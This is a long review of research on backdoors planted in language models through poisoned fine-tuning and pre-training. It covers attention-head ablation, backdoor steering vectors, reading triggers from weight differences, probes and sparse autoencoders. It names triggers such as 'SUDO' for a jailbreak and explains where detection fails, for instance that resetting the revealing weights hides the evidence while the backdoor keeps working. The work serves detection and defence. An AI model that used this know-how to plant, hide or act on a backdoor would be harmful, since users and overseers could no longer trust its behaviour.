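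The method worked less well in GPT-2 Medium. Replacements for layers 2 and 3 raised the ASR from 0.12 to only 0.19. In a GPT-2 Medium that had not been trained on poisoned data, similar replacements produced an ASR of 0.03. This rose to 0.06 when the researchers also mixed part of a curse word's embedding into the embeddings of the trigger phrase.

In a last experiment, freezing the layer 2 MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning reduced the final ASR from 0.29 to 0.14. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 instead reduced it to between 0.12 and 0.14, even though removing modules that deep from the finished model had little effect. The weights that help plant a backdoor during training can therefore differ from the weights the finished backdoor depends on. Lamparth and Reuel describe their results as "compelling and empirical, but not necessary and sufficient".

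### Ranking attention heads by their effect

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied attention heads in two much larger models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a simple correction to each weight matrix. They planted three backdoors, each in its own copy of the model:

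- Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article make the model label sports news as "World".
- The phrase "Current year: 2024" before a harmless request makes it refuse with a fixed sentence.
- The word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes it comply (a jailbreak).

To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output at the last position of the prompt over many triggered prompts. They then ran prompts without the trigger, overwrote one head's output with its triggered average, and measured how much more likely the planted answer became. For an ordinary prompt $x$, a planted answer $y'$ of $|y'|$ tokens, and a head with output $a$ and triggered average $\bar{a}$, the effect is

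$$P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar{a})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't automatically score lower. For example, a four-token answer with a probability of 0.0016 has a typical probability of 0.2 per token. If overwriting a head raises the answer's probability to 0.0081, the typical probability rises to 0.3, so the head's effect is 0.1.

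Most heads had almost no effect. In Llama-2, one head in layer 30 raised the typical probability of the fixed refusal by about 20%. Yu and colleagues then set the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts:

| Model | Backdoor | ASR before | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | News label | 100% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
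| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | News label | 91.9% | 59.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads is enough to reduce the attack success rate by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version presented at ICML 2026, repeats this claim. The table supports it for two of the six backdoors, both in Llama-2. Qwen2.5 has only 784 heads, so removing the same number, 32, takes out about 4% of them, and this reduced the attack success rate by between 9% and 67%.

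In Llama-2, a single head can push the model noticeably towards the fixed refusal without the trigger, but removing the four highest-ranked heads left the attack success rate at 100%, so those four weren't necessary for the backdoor. Yu and colleagues don't report results for removing 32 random heads, so the table doesn't show how much of each fall in the success rate depends on choosing the right ones.

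General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the jailbreak result in Llama-2. An answer counts as a successful attack unless it contains a refusal phrase, so gibberish would normally count as a success. General damage could explain the news-label result, because a damaged classifier that gave sports articles any label other than "World" would also have a low attack success rate (ASR).

### How the models answer after ablation

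Yu and colleagues don't report clean performance after removing the heads. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reports it for the fixed refusal. The replication repeated the experiment on both models with 256 prompts that were not used in fine-tuning. After 32 heads were removed, the ASR was 65% for Llama-2 and 74% for Qwen2.5, similar to the original results.

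The attack success rate (ASR) for this backdoor counts only answers containing the exact planted sentence. The replication therefore used another language model to label each answer good, strange, wrong or refused, and its author checked 280 of these labels by hand. After the heads were removed from Llama-2, 58 of the 256 answers contained a variation such as "We are sorry" instead of the planted sentence. Counting all refusals, the backdoor still worked on about 99% of triggered prompts, so the removal had changed little besides the wording of the refusal.

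Removing the chosen heads from Qwen2.5 restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones. Answers to ordinary prompts got worse after only two heads were removed, before the backdoor had weakened much, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. Llama-2's ordinary answers also got worse. The chosen heads are therefore neither necessary for this backdoor nor specific to it. The damage would be explained if the backdoor and ordinary behavior share heads. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reports substantial overlap between trigger heads and heads with an ordinary function in models whose triggers were planted during pre-training.

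### A vector that switches the backdoor on and off

Yu and colleagues also added up the triggered average outputs of the 32 highest-ranked heads to get a single "backdoor vector". They added this vector to the residual stream at one layer, at the last position of an ordinary prompt, or subtracted it there from a triggered prompt. The table gives the strongest effect at any layer:

| Model | Backdoor | ASR without trigger, vector added | ASR with trigger, vector subtracted |
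|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | News label | 0% to 48.4% | 100% to 1.6% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 0% to 66.0% | 100% to 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | Jailbreak | 0% to 85.2% | 75.8% to 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | News label | 0% to 100% | 91.9% to 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 0% to 48.1% | 100% to 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Jailbreak | 0% to 26.6% | 78.9% to 55.9% |

Adding vectors from 32 random heads had far less effect, producing an ASR of at most 6.7%. This is good evidence that the chosen heads' outputs contain something specific to the backdoor. However, Yu and colleagues don't mention making the vectors equally long, and a longer vector disturbs the model more.

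The vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27. It therefore seems to act as a signal that later layers turn into the planted answer, rather than directly pushing the output towards particular words.

Subtracting the vector repairs the model less well than the table suggests. In the replication, subtraction at layer 20 gave Llama-2 its lowest ASR, but 69.5% of its answers were then "Sorry. I can not help with that", which isn't the planted sentence. Subtraction at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. At the layer that restored the most good answers, 30.5% of Llama-2's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6% without the trigger's influence. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 20.7% and 73.8%.

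### Flattening the attention of a single head

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects from single heads in *Backdoor Collapse*. Their main example is a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and puts "Aha" before its answer when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". They made a head attend equally to the current token and every earlier one, rather than setting its output to zero. The head still passes information on but can no longer single out the trigger.

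Flattening one attention head in layer 18, the layer that mattered most, lowered the attack success rate by 40.2% on average. For two further triggers planted for the study, the average reductions were 53.6% and 47.8%, and individual results ranged from 38.2% to 60.2%.

These results are oddly even. Flattening the least important head lowered the ASR by 39.8% for the original trigger, and flattening the most important lowered it by 43.2%. If a few heads in the layer carried the trigger, flattening the others should do very little. One possible explanation is that each test affected several heads, because Qwen2.5 uses each key matrix for seven heads and flattening one may have scaled the matrix down for the others. Another is that flattening disturbs the model in general, and a disturbed model might well stop writing "Aha". Lin and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after the ablation.

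A second test used a Llama-2-7B model whose poisoned training rewarded harmful answers after the word "CalatheaOrnata". Flattening one attention head in layer 5 or layer 11 lowered the attack success rate by 97% on average, compared with 19% to 28% in layers 4, 6 and 7. An attack again counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. Garbled output would therefore still count as a success, so simple damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the drop. But the model might have started refusing everything, which only tests on harmless prompts would reveal.

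Lin and colleagues also found that different backdoors cluster together. They planted two new triggers in an already backdoored model, both of which made it answer "What can I say". In a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, prompts with the old trigger lay close to prompts with the new ones and far from ordinary prompts. In the middle layers, the different triggers followed different paths.

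This doesn't show that backdoors share a location. Lin and colleagues point out that after the new training, the old trigger also tended to produce "What can I say". Activations in the last layer largely determine the next word, so prompts with the same answer should have similar activations there. The full method also includes a training penalty that pulls the new triggers' activations together.

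The added training also changed which layer mattered most, from layer 18 to layer 4 in Qwen2.5. In the Llama-2 model, the effect of flattening a head fell from 97% to 22% in layer 5 and rose from 19% to 96% in layer 7. The model had probably learned a new response to the old trigger by then, so the measurements before and after may be of different behaviours. Even so, the response to the same phrase can depend on different layers after a little more training.

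### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

Researchers can also look for a trigger by comparing attention in backdoored and clean models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that certain heads in backdoored models attend far more to the trigger's tokens than heads in clean models do. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that triggers give certain heads very consistent attention patterns in several models.

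The difficulty is that two models differ in more than the trigger. Poisoned fine-tuning also changes how a model handles ordinary text, and even two training runs that differ only in their random seed change partly different weights. It is better to measure what the trigger does within each model and then compare the two effects. If $A(x)$ is some measure of a head's attention on prompt $x$, and $x + t$ is the same prompt with the trigger, the relevant quantity is

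$$\big[A_{\text{pois}}(x+t) - A_{\text{pois}}(x)\big] - \big[A_{\text{clean}}(x+t) - A_{\text{clean}}(x)\big]$$

Suppose a head in the poisoned model gives 60% of its attention to the trigger's position, and the same head in the clean model gives 20%. With a harmless phrase in that position, the figures are 50% and 15%. The trigger therefore raises attention by 10 points in the poisoned model and 5 in the clean one, so it accounts for only $10 - 5 = 5$ points of the 40-point difference between the models. A head can attend to the trigger and still have little effect on the answer, so showing that the head matters requires ablation or patching.

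### Reading the trigger from the weights

Planting a trigger also leaves traces in the weights that can be clear enough to reveal the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. If the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the model agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The backdoor worked almost every time, and accuracy on prompts without a trigger stayed at about 88%.

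Khilar subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and measured how strongly the difference, in early MLP layers, acts on each token in the vocabulary. This score alone is nearly useless. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model have a correlation of 0.78, so they mostly reflect the base model. The method therefore compares each token $v$ with its own scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

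$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\tau_v}$$

Here $s_v$ is the token's score in the suspect model, and $\mu_v$ and $\tau_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. With SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium, the top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

The backdoor works without the early weights that the method reads. When Khilar reset all of them to their values in the base model, the ASR was still 97%. The trace in those weights is therefore either a side effect of learning the trigger or one of several copies, and a defender who reset only the most revealing weights would remove the evidence but leave the backdoor working. In a 32-layer model, no group of four consecutive layers was necessary, but the first eight layers together were. Khilar interprets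 this to mean that the backdoor's machinery is shallow and redundant.

### Recovered triggers and linear probes

Other methods run the suspect model. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it extracts memorised poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by their effects on the model's output and attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

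The scanner depends on the model reproducing its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trigger is an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. A trigger that is a style or topic has no fixed string for the model to memorise. Even when the scanner works, it identifies the trigger but not where the model processes it.

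Linear probes test whether activations contain a signal. In 2024, Anthropic tried them on "sleeper agents", models with planted triggers that make them behave harmfully. A simple linear probe subtracts the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set to get a direction $d$, then scores a new activation $h$ as $d \cdot h$. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports an AUROC above 99% for these probes, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt on which the model was about to misbehave scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. Generic contrasting prompts without the trigger were enough to find such a direction.

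Yu and colleagues trained small non-linear classifiers on their models' activations and could tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones with 90% to 100% accuracy from the first layer on. This accuracy is less impressive because the triggered prompts contain an unusual word or phrase, which an unpoisoned model's activations would probably reveal too. Anthropic's result is more informative because its probes didn't need examples of the trigger.

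But neither result shows that the model uses the signal the probe detects. *LLM Forensics* (2026) notes that in models with triggers planted during pre-training, a feature can rank highly by its apparent contribution to the output even though changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

### A low-rank change, a direction and a subnetwork

Findings about low-rank changes and directions can sound like evidence for a small subnetwork, because all three descriptions are compact. They are compact in different ways. A mask selects individual weights or neurons. A low-rank change is one that a few directions describe, and it can still alter every weight. For example,

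$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\4&2&2\\6&3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the same row, but adding it to a matrix changes all nine entries. LoRA builds its corrections in this way. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 takes 131,072 trained numbers, but it generally changes all 16.8 million weights.

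Conversely, a change to very few weights can have a high rank. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the same matrix changes 0.02% of its weights, and this change has the full rank of 4,096. In the reinforcement learning results, most weights were likewise unchanged, and the changes had nearly full rank.

A direction in the residual stream is different again, because it describes activations. One can remove a direction $d$ of length 1 from an activation without deleting any weight:

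$$h' = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$$

If the backdoor's direction $d$ in the residual stream is spread equally over 4,096 coordinates, zeroing one coordinate removes only 1/4,096 of the signal. Zeroing enough coordinates to remove the whole signal would also destroy everything else in the residual stream. A backdoor can therefore depend on a single direction even when a defender can't disable it by removing a small set of neurons.

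The fixed refusal in Qwen2.5 shows this difference. Removing the 32 chosen heads left an attack success rate of 90.6%, but subtracting the vector made from the same heads' outputs lowered it to 25%. Other heads or MLP layers may write to the same direction, which would explain why the signal survives removing the heads but not subtracting the vector.

The vector triggers a refusal in a complete model, where all the other components still turn the signal into an answer, so that ability doesn't make it a sufficient subnetwork either. A LoRA correction doesn't isolate the backdoor, because removing the whole correction removes both the backdoor and everything the model learned from the clean examples.

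### Early MLP layers or attention heads?

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers tested. Yu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, so they could not have found an important MLP layer. Lamparth and Reuel removed one whole attention layer at a time, which can miss a group of heads spread over many layers, particularly if other heads compensate for the removed ones. In Llama-2, removing up to eight top-ranked heads often did very little, but removing 16 or 32 sometimes had a large effect.

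Early MLP layers may also recognise the trigger at its own position, with attention heads then carrying the signal to the position where the answer begins. Yu and colleagues measured the heads at that position, while in the toy models of the GPT-2 study the signal hardly had to be moved. None of these studies tests this account directly, which would require patching both MLP layers and heads, at every position, in the same model.

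The location of a backdoor also depends on how the attacker plants it. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that changes to the trigger's embedding are important, but Khilar's backdoors worked with the embeddings frozen. Khilar also cites an attack that trains only the trigger's embeddings and reaches an attack success rate of 93.5% to 98.3%, and another that writes a backdoor directly into the weights and works best in the middle layers. So an attacker can partly choose the location, and a result for one attack may not hold for another.

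Even with the same method and training recipe, the effect of removing attention heads depends on the model and the backdoor. Removing 32 heads lowered the attack success rate of the jailbreak backdoor by 95% in Llama-2 but by only 31% in Qwen2.5. In Llama-2, it lowered the attack success rate of the fixed-refusal backdoor by 30%. The three backdoors differ in both trigger and planted behaviour, so it isn't clear which of the two explains the difference between backdoors.

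The studies disagree most about the trigger "Current year: 2024" in Qwen2.5-7B. In one study, flattening a single attention head reduced the backdoor's attack success rate by about 40%, while in the other, setting the top two heads to zero left it at 100%. The model and trigger are essentially the same, so the difference could come from the planted answer ("Aha" or a refusal), the training or the kind of ablation. Applying both ablations to both models, with ordinary prompts as a control, would separate the effect of the ablation from the effects of the planted answer and the training.

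## How triggers planted in pre-training work in the Gaperon models

A model learns to respond to a trigger planted in its pre-training data while it is still learning its languages, whereas a backdoor added by fine-tuning comes after the model has learned nearly everything else it knows. Three papers from 2026 examine pre-training triggers in a family of models called Gaperon. They trace a trigger further through the network than studies of fine-tuned models do, and they measure how much the network's processing of the trigger overlaps with its processing of ordinary language.

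### Two Latin phrases in trillions of tokens

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe the French-English language models they trained at Inria, a French public research institute. The models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and the later papers call the smallest one 1B. Training used 2 to 4 trillion tokens of text, 24% to 39% of which was French, depending on the stage.

The Gaperon team planted two harmless backdoors in the models' pre-training text. According to *LLM Forensics*, the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models switch from English to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them switch to German. In a poisoned sample, an English sentence switches to the other language after the trigger. For example, one sample mentions automatic brewers in English, then continues in German about coffee and tea after the German trigger.

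Godey and colleagues used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, and the models saw each sample once. The trigger tokens made up at most 0.00005% of the training text. On 1,000 new English documents, the triggers worked nearly every time in the two larger models:

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

The Gaperon models suit research on backdoors because their weights and triggers are public, nobody has to release a dangerous model, and a program can check which language a continuation is in. The planted behaviour is also an ordinary ability. Gaperon writes French after French text as well as after the French trigger, so researchers can compare the two within one model and don't need an unpoisoned one.

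### Heads that serve both the trigger and the language

Lasnier and colleagues, in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers have attention heads of their own or use the heads that handle ordinary French and German. They took 1,000 English passages newer than the models' training text and split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. Another language model translated both parts. They then ran two experiments with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

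- To find trigger heads, they placed a trigger between an English context and a continuation in French or German. Some runs had the real trigger, and others had one of ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. They averaged each head's output over the runs with the real trigger and copied this average into the runs with a fake one, a single head at a time.
- To find language heads, they left out the trigger. They averaged each head's output over runs with a context in French (or another language) and copied it into runs with an English context.

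In both experiments, a head's score is the resulting increase in the log-probability of the continuation's first token. Averaging removes what is specific to one passage and leaves what the head does consistently.

At most ten heads stood out in each experiment, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring trigger heads, $A$, with the ten highest-scoring language heads, $B$. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either:

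$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

where $X$ is the number of shared heads. Across the three models, the index for a trigger and its own language was between 0.18 and 0.43. An index of 0.18 means three shared heads out of ten ($3/17$), and 0.43 means six ($6/14$). In the 8B model, the French trigger shared five heads with ordinary French, and the German trigger shared six with ordinary German.

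Chance can't explain this overlap. In a model with $N$ heads, two random sets of ten share $100/N$ heads on average, which is about 0.2 in the 1B model ($N = 512$) and 0.1 in the 8B model ($N = 1{,}024$). The probability of sharing at least five is below one in a million. Even sharing three in the 1B model has a probability of only about six in 10,000.

This baseline treats every head as equally likely to be chosen, but the trigger heads are mostly in the upper layers. Even if heads were chosen only from the top third of the 8B model's layers, the expected overlap would rise to only about 0.3 heads.

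Italian and Spanish, which no trigger leads to, served as controls. Patching with Italian or Spanish contexts picked out many of the same heads as patching with French or German ones, so these heads handle the choice of language in general and are not a by-product of the poisoning.

The shared heads also seem to do similar work in both situations. For the top shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output after a trigger with the average output after ordinary text in the same language, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Comparing French with German gave values closer to zero.

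The title's claim that triggers "hijack" language circuits fits these results, but it covers only part of how a trigger works. Gaperon has to raise the scores of French words whether it writes French because of the trigger or because of a French context, so some overlap close to the output was likely. The same reasoning doesn't apply to recognising the trigger, because training on ordinary French doesn't teach a model to tell one Latin phrase from ten similar ones.

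A second patching experiment suggests that this recognition happens much earlier. Lasnier and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at one token and one layer from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one. The information that distinguishes the real trigger had gathered at its last token after 7.5% to 25% of the layers. They conclude that triggers do not form new circuits. The evidence supports this for the components that produce the language, but does not show whether the model has dedicated components for recognising the trigger.

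### Removing the shared heads

Patching shows that a head can push the model towards French, but not that the model needs the head to produce French. To test this, Lasnier and colleagues ablated the heads common to both lists and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. They measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives less probability to the actual text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

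For German, the perplexity of the continuation rose in all three models, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German context. This suggests that the heads matter for German and that removing them to disable the trigger would harm ordinary German too. The effect ranged from about 0.2 to 50 and was much smaller in the 8B model than in the other two. The researchers have no clear explanation for this difference.

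For French, ablation made the 1B model noticeably worse but had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training text, which may have given the larger models several ways to produce the language. That would resemble the backup heads in GPT-2, which took over when researchers removed the main ones. The shared heads are not necessary for French in the two larger models, so a defender couldn't disable the French trigger there by removing them.

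### Following the French trigger through the 8B model

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced one trigger in more detail. They appended the French trigger, which is nine tokens long, to English prompts and looked at the model's scores for the next token. Their measure, $LD$, is the average score of a set of typical French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. In a corrupted run, they replaced the embeddings of the trigger tokens with random noise. They then restored one component to its value in the working run and calculated how much of the French preference came back:

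$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here "clean" means the run with the intact trigger. Typical values of the difference in this experiment are 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If restoring a component raises the difference from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery is $4.0/6.4$, or 62.5%.

The model first has to combine nine tokens into one signal. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last token, layer by layer, the recovery rose gradually between layers 3 and 7 (of 32, counting from 0). They then restored individual heads in layers 3 to 6. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten best together recovered 20% to 25%. With the trigger's tokens in random order, all 128 heads had almost no effect.

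The trigger's effect on the model depends heavily on the order of tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original form and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, but only 69.8% of the time when the word order was completely reversed. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, French came out ahead of English for just 12% of prompts.

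A possible explanation is that early attention heads assemble each word separately and add the results to the residual stream. Addition gives the same result in any order, so word order would hardly matter. The trigger detector has therefore learned a looser pattern than the exact phrase in the training text, much as the *ToxScreen* models reacted to names that resembled their triggers.

### A signal that language probes miss

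Between layers 8 and 30, hardly any single component seems to build on the signal, and the residual stream mostly carries it forward. To examine the signal, Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes labelled ordinary French text correctly at every layer. For triggered prompts, the probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers and rose to almost 1 only at the very end.

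The researchers interpret this as a "latent detour" in which the signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that separates French from English. They caution that the difference between a French sentence and its English translation points in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger seems best hidden, the direction varies across the 30 sentence pairs, so there is no stable French-English direction for the signal to be perpendicular to.

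The probes may also classify triggered prompts as English for a simpler reason. A triggered prompt consists of English text and three Latin words, with no French. A probe trained on complete French and English sentences may have learned to recognise the language of the text so far, rather than the language the model is about to write. In that case the probes are right about the prompt, and nothing is hidden. Probes trained on English requests for a French translation would be a better test, because in those requests the language of the prompt also differs from the language of the output.

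Either way, someone who scans the middle layers for signs of French with probes of this kind will miss the trigger, but a probe trained on triggered prompts might find it easily.

The French preference appears in the scores mainly in the last layer, where the MLP writes most of it into the output. Restoring this MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect, roughly three times as much as any other component. But earlier layers determined the switch to French, since the MLP's restored output comes from a run in which all 31 previous layers had already processed the intact trigger.

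The attention heads of layer 17 had the next largest effect, 22%, though it varied widely between prompts. Their role is unclear, because switching off the layer's attention output did not reliably stop the trigger. But when the researchers blocked attention to the trigger's tokens, layers 0 and 17 again appeared to matter most, so some heads may still be attending to the trigger phrase long after layer 7.

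### One token position

In this account, the trigger's effect passes through the last token of the prompt. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with a working trigger and, one layer at a time, replaced the residual stream at that position with values from a corrupted run. Doing this at any layer eliminated the model's preference for French. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger tokens made hardly any difference.

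The result is unavoidable in the last layer, because the model computes its next token from that position alone. It is more informative in the early and middle layers, because later heads could still have reread the phrase from the other trigger tokens and restored the switch. They mostly did not, so the French trigger seems to have no backup at another position, although the model may have backups for some of the heads involved.

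In six of ten test cases, corrupting the prompt with noise made the model write broken text, such as repeated characters or fragments of code, so the team repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger's tokens. The recovery from restoring the final MLP changed by no more than about 3 percentage points, and overwriting the last position still removed around 95% of the effect. But the recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, so a substantial part of the signal may reach the last token earlier than the noise experiments suggest.

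The trigger needs the last position to work, but this bottleneck is less useful to a defender than it seems because the position also holds everything the model needs to continue the prompt sensibly. Overwriting it can produce nonsense with either kind of corruption. Kulumba and colleagues saw this in sample outputs but did not measure how often it happens.

### Features that detect and features that control

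Antoun and colleagues, in *LLM Forensics*, tried to split the activations at this position into smaller pieces. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the 1B and 8B models. An SAE is a separate model that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j\, d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, $h_j$ measures how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. For any token, nearly all the $h_j$ are zero. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, such as the presence of a trigger.

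The researchers separated two questions about each feature. The first is whether it detects the trigger. They recorded whether the feature was active on the last token of 5,000 triggered prompts and on the tokens of two control sets, 10,000 requests for translation and 100,000 documents from the training mixture. The translation requests matter because a feature that stands for "write French now" would be active there too. They summarised the result with the F1 score:

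$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts, and $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. A feature in the last layer had $R = 95\%$ but $P = 19\%$, which gives an F1 of only 32%. It was active on almost every triggered prompt and on plenty of other text.

The researchers also tested whether the feature controls the behaviour. To test suppression, they set the activity of up to ten candidate features to zero on triggered prompts. To test induction, they added a feature's direction to the activations on English prompts without a trigger, a method called steering. A language-identification program then labelled the continuations of 100 prompts.

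The following results come from layer 15 of the 8B model. They cover three SAEs, one for each kind of activation, and the researchers tested each of them on both triggers. All three learned from a version of the training mixture in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger:

| Trigger | Activations used | Best F1 | Target language after steering, no trigger | Target language with trigger, before and after removing features |
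|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 1% | 97%, 100% |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 1% | 100%, 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 82%, 3% |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 93%, 96% |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 95%, 93% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92%, 0% |

All three SAEs contain a nearly perfect detector for each trigger, but only features from the residual stream control the output. Removing those features returned the model to English on 89% of the prompts with the French trigger and 97% of those with the German one, so the intervention did more than garble the output.

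Some of this contrast comes from where the SAEs are placed. Removing a feature from the attention output of layer 15 doesn't remove what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. If the model assembles the trigger signal in layers 3 to 7, as Kulumba and colleagues found, removing a feature from one later attention layer is unlikely to stop it. The results for attention and MLP outputs are still a good reason not to assume that a feature that detects the trigger also causes the triggered behavior. But they don't show that attention heads or MLPs are unimportant for the trigger.

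### How dependable are the controlling features?

The best results also depend on the SAE. Another one, trained on the same residual-stream activations with a dictionary four times as large, still had a detector with an F1 of 1.00, but steering with it produced French on only 4% of prompts, and removing its features lowered the triggered French rate from 89% to 28%. Two further residual-stream SAEs reconstructed the activations so poorly that inserting them stopped the French trigger from working even with no features removed. The 89% figure is therefore the best of many attempts, and a defender couldn't count on finding such a feature with a single SAE.

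The German trigger is the clearest case of one that is easier to suppress than to imitate. Removing residual-stream features eliminated the German response, but steering with them never produced German. In a separate series of SAEs covering nearly every layer, steering succeeded at most 1% of the time for German, compared with 54% for French. German made up less than 1% of the training text, which Antoun and colleagues suggest was too little for one direction to switch the language.

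One of their own results counts against this explanation. When they trained SAEs on text without triggers, a layer-15 feature steered the 8B model into German on 93% of prompts, so one direction can be enough for German. The features that failed may have done so because they responded to the trigger without specifying a language.

The lists of detectors support this reading. In the layer-15 residual-stream SAE from the table, the same feature is the best detector for both the French and German triggers. It seems to detect that one of the planted phrases has appeared, so something else must determine which language the model uses. The 8B model had shared detectors like this in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible, while the 1B model had none in ten such layers.

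The shared feature is the strongest evidence in the three papers for a dedicated component. It is active on practically every triggered prompt and hardly ever on translation requests or ordinary documents, so the model apparently doesn't use it for ordinary language. The backdoor also relies on the heads that write the chosen language, which the model already uses for ordinary text. A backdoor can thus combine a dedicated recogniser with existing output heads, as one would expect if training builds only what the network doesn't already have.

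Antoun and colleagues did not test whether removing the features harms the model's performance on ordinary text, and labelling an output "English" doesn't show that the English is as good as before. A feature that is almost never active without the trigger should be safe to remove, but they removed up to ten at a time, and some were much weaker detectors of the trigger. Inserting an SAE also changes the model's activations on all text.

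### A few heads or many?

Lasnier and colleagues describe the heads involved in the French trigger as localised, while Kulumba and colleagues, studying the same trigger in the same 8B model, describe the heads they found as distributed. The difference in layers explains most of the disagreement. Kulumba and colleagues measured individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model puts the phrase together. The heads that Lasnier and colleagues single out for French include one in layer 27 and two in layer 30, close to the output. Many early heads therefore each contribute a little to recognising the phrase, and a few late heads carry information about which language to write in.

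The different layers don't fully explain the disagreement between the two studies. Kulumba and colleagues also restored whole attention layers one at a time, and none had a larger effect than layer 17, at 22%. If the late heads played a major part in the switch, layers 27 and 30 should have stood out too. Layer 17 does appear in both studies, since Lasnier and colleagues found a head there that responds to both triggers.

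Differences in method may explain the rest. One team scored the first token of a particular continuation and compared the real trigger with fake Latin ones. The other scored French words in general and used noise. Another possible explanation is that the late heads carry the choice of French without being needed for it. That would fit the ablation in the 8B model, where removing the shared heads made no significant difference to French.

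The French trigger's signal passes through one token, but many heads build it, none contributing much by itself. The components that turn this signal into French output are also used for ordinary text. A researcher who measures only one of these properties could reasonably call the backdoor either localised or distributed, depending on the property.

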